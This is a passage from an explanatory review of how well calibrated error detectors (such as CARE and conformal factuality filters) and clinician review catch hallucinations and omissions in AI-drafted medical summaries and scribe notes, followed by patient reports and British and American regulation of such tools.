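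GPT-5 had missed about half of the hallucinations that the clinicians marked in visit notes. CARE still flagged most of them because GPT-5-mini had given them low scores. But three of the 15 visit notes (20%) contained an unflagged hallucination by one clinician's labels, and four (27%) did by the other's. Both rates are above the limit, though 15 notes are too few to show that the true rate exceeds it. Across all 46 documents, the rate was 9% or 11%, depending on whose labels are used.

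The most serious risk is that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which come from the same model family, both miss the same false sentence. Of 19 hallucinations that GPT-5 missed in the visit notes, GPT-5-mini gave seven a perfect support score, so no useful threshold could have caught them. In a simulated bad case of such shared mistakes, the failure rate for discharge summaries rose from 13% to 27%.

A hospital could avoid this by having clinicians label the calibration documents. The discharge summaries averaged about 36 sentences, so one person working at the speed of the clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study would need almost 150 hours to check 100 summaries for hallucinations alone. Different clinicians would also produce different labels. In the hospital courses, one clinician marked 12 sentences as hallucinated and the other marked six, and they agreed on only four.

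### When the model, hospital or type of note changes

The guarantee holds only if new documents resemble the calibration documents. Switching to a new summarising model breaks this condition, because the old labels describe sentences that a different model wrote. Bedi and colleagues repeated the labelling and calibration for three other models, and the failure rates stayed below 15%, but the amount a clinician would have to check varied widely between models. CARE flagged about 14% of the sentences in Llama's visit notes, 38% in Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62% in GPT-5's.

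This doesn't show that GPT-5 hallucinated more than Llama. The team suggests that the newer models wrote more sentences that the judge rated only partly supported, a category that could include reasonable inferences. But a clinician who has to check 62% of a note might as well read all of it. A hospital may also not know when it needs to recalibrate, since some vendors, including the one in Nakano and Imura's study, don't disclose which model they use.

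The omission thresholds were more reliable when the text changed. The team applied the thresholds from each dataset to the other four, and the loss stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases. In the remaining case, which applied thresholds from the private discharge summaries to the Boston hospital courses, the loss was 15.5%. The safety margin in the omission test probably offset much of the effect of changing datasets. The hallucination thresholds have no such margin, and the team did not report applying them to other datasets. When the team calibrated them on short discharge records and tested them on long ones, 17.5% of summaries had an unflagged hallucination.

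If a hospital knows how its documents differ from the calibration set, it can correct for the difference by weighting the labelled documents, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do in *Conformal Risk Control*. If long records are twice as common at the hospital as in the calibration set, each long record in the set counts for more. This only works if records of the same kind have the same pattern of errors in both places.

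If new documents differ from the calibration documents in an unknown way, there is still a proven upper bound on the error rate, but small differences can make it useless. If each of 99 calibration documents comes from a distribution that differs from the new documents' distribution by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.15 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.14, which is above 100%. In practice, a hospital would have to label some of its own documents and recalibrate.

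### Did the flags help clinicians?

Bedi and colleagues also had three clinicians review 75 visit notes and hospital courses, 37 with CARE's flags and 38 without. The clinicians highlighted important source sentences that the summary had left out, then edited the summary. With the flags, the share of omissions brought to the reviewer's attention rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes on average, with or without the flags.

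The 79.0% counts an omission if the clinician highlighted it or if CARE flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. CARE's flags alone covered 56.7% of the omissions. If clinicians had worked exactly as they did without CARE, and the two sets of finds were independent, together they would have covered

1 − (1 − 0.504) × (1 − 0.567) ≈ 0.79

The main result is what one would expect from combining the two lists. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves is a better measure of whether the flags helped. It rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

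There is no sign that CARE's flags improved the final summaries. According to an automated check, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags. Clinicians corrected 56% of hallucinated sentences with CARE and 47% without it, but the flags can't explain the difference, because clinicians using CARE edited unflagged hallucinations slightly more often than flagged ones.

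All three clinicians were co-authors, and the flags came from an earlier version of CARE. The current version catches about 90% of omissions in these two datasets, so it might help more. But its thresholds would produce about 47 omission flags per review for the same mix of documents, up from about 25, so reviews might take longer than 11 minutes.

### Deleting doubtful claims

CARE's rule for hallucinations comes from an earlier method that deletes doubtful text instead of flagging it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes the method. GPT-4 wrote an answer and split it into claims, and each claim was scored by how often it reappeared in five other answers to the same question. The software deleted claims that scored below a calibrated threshold and merged the rest into a new text. If the limit on answers with errors is set at 20%, at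 least 80% of the new texts should contain no incorrect claims.

The method was tested on 50 biographies, among other tasks. It raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about a quarter to about 80%, while keeping around half of the original claims. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date of birth and award nominations but kept the outline of his career.

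A shorter biography is still useful, but wrongly deleting a sentence from a medical summary can create an omission. If CARE deleted the sentences it flags, an average visit note would lose about one hallucinated sentence and nearly three supported ones.

Deleting claims can also satisfy the guarantee without producing anything useful, since an empty answer contains no false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, using biographies, mathematics and general questions. Their models received a reference text, much as a summariser receives a record. When they set a strict limit, the filter often left little or nothing. The guarantee also failed when the test questions differed from the calibration questions, or when the team added plausible false claims. They recommend reporting how many answers survive and measuring accuracy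 only on those.

Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models scored claims at least as well as language models that rated their own confidence in each claim, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Bedi and colleagues found the opposite for medical summaries. To meet the same limit, an entailment model had to flag 40% to 74% of sentences, while GPT-5-mini had to flag 8% to 24%. The tasks differ, and GPT-5-mini may also have had an advantage because GPT-5, a closely related model, produced the labels.

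Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, point out that the original filter can be more reliable on some topics than others and can delete many accurate claims. When the filter would remove too much of a difficult answer, their method can keep more of it by giving that answer a weaker guarantee. They also train the scoring function to separate true claims from false ones better. They tested the method on medical questions, but not on summaries of patients' records.

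Software can also withhold a whole summary if it seems doubtful. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated two rules of this kind to the same 15% limit, the rules rejected between 28% and 84% of summaries, many of which contained no hallucination.

### Guaranteeing that important content stays

In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) calibrate extractive summaries, which are made of sentences copied from the source, for completeness. A language model scores each source sentence for importance, and the software keeps those above a threshold. Copying sentences can't introduce an invented diagnosis, but a copied sentence can still mislead if the summary leaves out a later note that corrected it.

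For each labelled document, the software finds the highest cut-off that would keep at least 80% of the important sentences. If there are 100 labelled documents and at most 20% of new documents may miss that 80% target, it sets the threshold at the 20th-lowest of these cut-offs. At least 80% of new documents should then keep at least 80% of their important sentences, provided they resemble the labelled ones.

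The resulting extracts were long. On short exchanges between doctors and patients, the best scoring model allowed the software to remove only 22% of sentences. GPT-4o mini had labelled 81% of the sentences important, so there was little to remove. But in transcripts of companies' earnings calls, where experts had marked only 10% of sentences as important, the best scoring model still allowed the software to remove only 37%. Kuwahara and colleagues did not test hospital records, which they note can exceed 200,000 words. An extract containing 63% of a record that long would be far too long for a discharge summary.

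They also told a language model to rewrite the extracts into shorter, smoother text without losing any information. On the earnings calls, the rewritten versions kept the required share of important content less often than the extracts did, but much more often than summaries written directly from the full transcript. The guarantee doesn't cover the rewritten text, and the rewriting model can add hallucinations, which copied extracts can't contain.

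## Do clinicians catch the errors that remain?

None of the methods above removes every error, so hospitals rely on the clinician who signs a summary to find the rest. In the CARE study, clinicians working without flags corrected only 47% of hallucinated sentences. Other studies suggest that reviewers find some kinds of error far more reliably than others.

### What reviewers find in AI drafts

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports the most direct test, a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive a discharge document that staff either assembled from a standard template or edited from an open-weight model's draft. The final analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

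| Error in the AI draft | Found in drafts | Corrected by clinicians | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 |

The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they weren't signing without looking, yet 20 of the 44 errors stayed in. If the errors were independent, the difference between the two rows is too large to be chance. But if the model misread the same abbreviation in draft after draft, the 22 wrong expansions would be weaker evidence than 22 separate mistakes.

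A wrongly expanded abbreviation is also a hallucination, because the source doesn't support it. In a medical note, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The wrong expansion puts a plausible diagnosis where the clinician expects one and removes the abbreviation that might have raised a doubt. An invented follow-up appointment is probably easier to spot, because the clinician knows whether they arranged one.

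Raters found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. That is reassuring, but only 58 of the records were AI-drafted, which is too few to rule out a rate of such discrepancies of up to about 5%. Families understood the two kinds of document equally well.

The NYU Langone study of hospital courses, mentioned earlier for its higher rate of inaccuracies in AI drafts, also tests clinician review, because residents edited every summary before senior physicians judged it. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, took 100 admissions, each with one hospital course written by the patient's own doctors and another by a tool in the record system. Ten residents had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each text, without being told which text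 was which. Eight senior physicians, who also didn't know the source of each text, then made a total of 200 comparisons between the edited pairs.

The senior physicians judged the edited AI version worse for invented or erroneous content in 52 comparisons (26%), better in 19 (9.5%) and no different in the other 129. It was only "slightly" worse in most of the 52, and the AI versions scored higher for completeness. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians who are short of time to make more documentation errors than they do now.

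That conclusion goes a little beyond the data. Nobody rated the summaries before the residents edited them, so the residents may have removed most of the AI's errors and still left more than the doctors' versions contained. The tool also ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had to work from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can read much more text at once, so they don't need that workaround.

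*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial in Kyoto that compared drafts before and after review. Seventeen doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented eye patients. Eight edited drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and nine started from an empty template. Experts who didn't know how each document had been produced rated six qualities, including freedom from hallucinations. The edited drafts scored higher than the documents written from the template on most of these qualities, and the unedited drafts had the lowest quality overall. Review therefore improved the drafts, but the ratings don't show what share of the errors the doctors found. All five raters were co-authors, and the hospital's eye department had developed the tool with a company.

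Editing can also remove useful content. In a South Korean study, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, both by hand and by editing AI drafts. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.03 for handwritten notes and 4.34 for unedited drafts. The physicians may have cut details they thought unimportant, which would lower a completeness score without harming anyone. They also worked fast, cutting writing time by 57% according to *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*.

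### Why errors get past a reviewer

One explanation is that the drafts read well. People tend to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes, which researchers call automation bias, and polished prose may strengthen the effect. William Small, who led the NYU study, told Becker's Hospital Review that users need to know that AI can persuade them a wrong statement is right. The residents in his experiment didn't know which drafts came from a machine, so if they trusted the AI drafts, it must have been because of the text itself rather than its source.

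The residents also changed less of the AI's text (31.5%, against 44.8% of the doctors' text). Small and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI drafts were better, but the residents could equally have accepted more than they should have. The amount of editing isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, since clinicians in the children's trial edited most of the drafts and still missed most of the wrong abbreviations. A cleaner test would be to plant the same errors in smooth and clumsy versions of the same summary.

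Time pressure is the simplest explanation. The AI's hospital courses at NYU averaged 282 words, or perhaps 15 sentences. VeriFact's clinicians took almost two and a half minutes to check each statement. At that pace, checking one hospital course would take more than half an hour. The residents had 13 minutes, including reading the record. A doctor who treated the patient would be quicker, because they already know much of what the record contains. But none of these studies gave some reviewers more time than others, so the size of the effect is unknown.

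Omissions are probably hard for people to notice, as they are for automatic judges, because a reader has to remember or reread the source to realise that something is missing. They are easier to notice in an ambient scribe's note than in a discharge summary, because the doctor who signs the note was in the room, while the doctor who signs the summary may have met the patient only that morning.

However, there is little evidence that people are worse at catching omissions than other errors. In the study of AI-drafted messages to patients mentioned earlier, physicians caught omissions about as often as other planted errors. In the Stanford pilot of discharge summaries, physicians reported omissions more than any other problem. According to TechTarget, their feedback on 100 summaries identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

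Those percentages include only what the physicians noticed. If they noticed hallucinations as often as the clinicians in the children's trial noticed unsupported additions, the true figure would be about 2.4%. If they noticed them only as often as those clinicians noticed wrong abbreviations, it would be about 7%.

### What trials of scribes have measured

Studies of scribes in daily use are much larger, but they mostly measure time and well-being. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX, another scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The two scribe groups had 48,349 visits, about two-thirds of the 72,000 that UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports for all three groups. The 48,349 therefore probably includes every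 visit to a physician who had been given a scribe, even if the physician didn't use it.

Nabla's users spent nearly 10% less time on documentation than the control group. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, reports that both products reduced the doctors' ratings of their workload. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises the accuracy result as continued "clinically significant inaccuracies" from both scribes.

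The trial's data on inaccuracies came from a survey of the physicians, and nobody checked the notes against what was said in the visits. A survey can show that doctors keep finding errors, but a doctor who overlooks a wrong dose won't report it, so careless review makes a scribe appear safer.

Other studies share this weakness. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a two-month pilot with 31 physicians, the physicians assessed 4.7% of the notes for errors (356 of 7,545). Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* audited their own notes and considered the scribe safe as long as someone checked every note before submitting it. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed British family doctors. Of about 140 who used a scribe, 32% said they saw errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications.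 Yet 55% rated the scribe's notes better than their standard ones.

Two further studies had other aims. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a randomised trial of ambient AI's effect on the well-being of 66 clinicians. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* examines time spent in the record system by more than 1,800 scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians.

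None of this evidence shows how often a scribe's errors harm patients. Even a full audit of the notes would only count errors, most of which harm nobody. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow the patients and compare them with patients whose doctors wrote their own notes, which would take a very large trial. If scribe errors seriously harmed one patient in every 10,000 visits, the scribe groups in Lukac and colleagues' trial would have had about five such cases, too few to distinguish from the harm that ordinary notes cause. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, call safety the field's urgent unanswered question and ask for this comparison of clinical outcomes.

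### What patients have noticed

Patients who read their records find some of the errors that clinicians miss. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began its research after people complained to local branches about errors in their notes. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people sent in.

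One contributor, a health professional, found a misdiagnosis in a summary of their own care and had it corrected. Another, who has a communication disability, read AI-generated notes that didn't match what they had meant to say. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more of the watchdog's cases. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the coating of the nerves, but the scribe dropped "null" and the patient was told they had the condition. Another note recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

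Forty-four volunteered stories can't be used to estimate an error rate, and one of them described a letter as more accurate than usual. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do. The poll is better evidence of what people want. In it, 69% said they would feel more comfortable with a scribe if the professional clearly committed to checking its output.

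### What regulators require

In Britain, most scribes that only summarise are not medical devices. Under the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026), a product's status depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A tool that summarises a consultation, or drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record, is not a device if it is intended for a clinician to review and edit the result. A product that suggests diagnoses, or orders tests without a clinician's approval, is a device.

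The guidance lists hallucination as a well-known hazard that manufacturers should reduce through design before relying on warnings. But under the guidance, an unintended output doesn't by itself give a product a new intended purpose. A scribe that wrote "peptic ulcer disease" when the doctor had named no diagnosis would apparently stay outside Britain's device rules, whereas Australia's regulator appears to take the stricter view described earlier.

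The people using the scribe are then mainly responsible for such an error. On the same day, the MHRA and the health service wrote jointly to hospital leaders. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) makes users responsible for reviewing and approving anything a scribe generates before relying on it for a patient's care. It also asks boards to train staff, consider automation bias and secure the right to monitor performance when a supplier updates its model.

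NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* gives more detailed advice. It advises hospitals to ask suppliers for evidence on the rate of errors and omissions, define their own measures of accuracy, and audit notes independently of the manufacturer. The guidance gives 99.9% as an example of a target for system uptime, but gives no example figure for accuracy.

NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) previously also required suppliers joining the national list of scribes to register as makers of a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, and to submit a document covering their model's accuracy. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* criticises the move away from device registration. Ending registration may remove less protection than it appears to, because outside certification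 begins only at the next class up, and the registry notice set no limit on a scribe's error rate.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including administrative software and some patient-record software that isn't meant to interpret records for diagnosis or treatment. A scribe that only drafts notes has a good case for falling outside the definition, and a stronger one than a scribe that recommends treatment. The Act sets no standard for faithfulness.

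Neither these British documents nor the American Act sets a maximum hallucination rate or requires calibrated confidence scores. NHS England comes closest by advising buyers to ask suppliers about errors, but it leaves each hospital to decide what counts as an error and how many are acceptable.

### Does a signature make the note safe?

The case for relying on review is that clinicians have information and incentives that no detector has. They heard the consultation, they often see the patient again, and their professional standing depends on what they sign. Clinicians in the children's trial removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions, and the Kyoto doctors turned the worst documents in the study into the best. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* concluded that AI narratives may be a viable option after human review, despite their extra errors.

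In *Logging the hazard* (Healthcare Today, 2026), the family doctor Tim Cooper argues that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not regulation. Cooper is a clinical director at Heidi, the scribe used by 86% of users in the British survey, so his employer benefits if the duty to prevent errors falls on its customers. Training might still help, because a doctor who knows that scribes expand abbreviations wrongly could look for that error, but none of the studies above tested such training.

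Critics reply that requiring clinicians to sign off notes makes them responsible for errors without giving them the means to check. The Royal College of Physicians expects blame for inaccurate notes to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals than it would under device rules. In BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates object that the MHRA's decision depends on doctors judging the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess. NHS England's guidance describes liability as "largely uncharted" and warns that a hospital may have to pay for a claim if the supplier doesn't accept responsibility or lacks enough insurance. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body announced an investigation on 6 August, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

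The critics' case is stronger for summaries of long hospital stays, where a reviewer can't check the whole record in three minutes, than for summaries of a ten-minute consultation the doctor has just finished. In both settings, the reviewer's tools matter as much as who signs. After its study, NYU Langone had every fact in an AI summary linked to its source note, so a doctor can check a doubtful sentence with a click. This should make it quicker to catch a wrong expansion of "MS", but not an omitted allergy, because the summary has no sentence about it to check.

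Hospitals could also measure which errors their own clinicians miss when reviewing drafts. Yesil recommends comparing each unedited draft with the final record to find the errors that survived, which is how the children's trial found the abbreviation problem. Someone would still have to check the drafts against their sources, but a sample would be enough.
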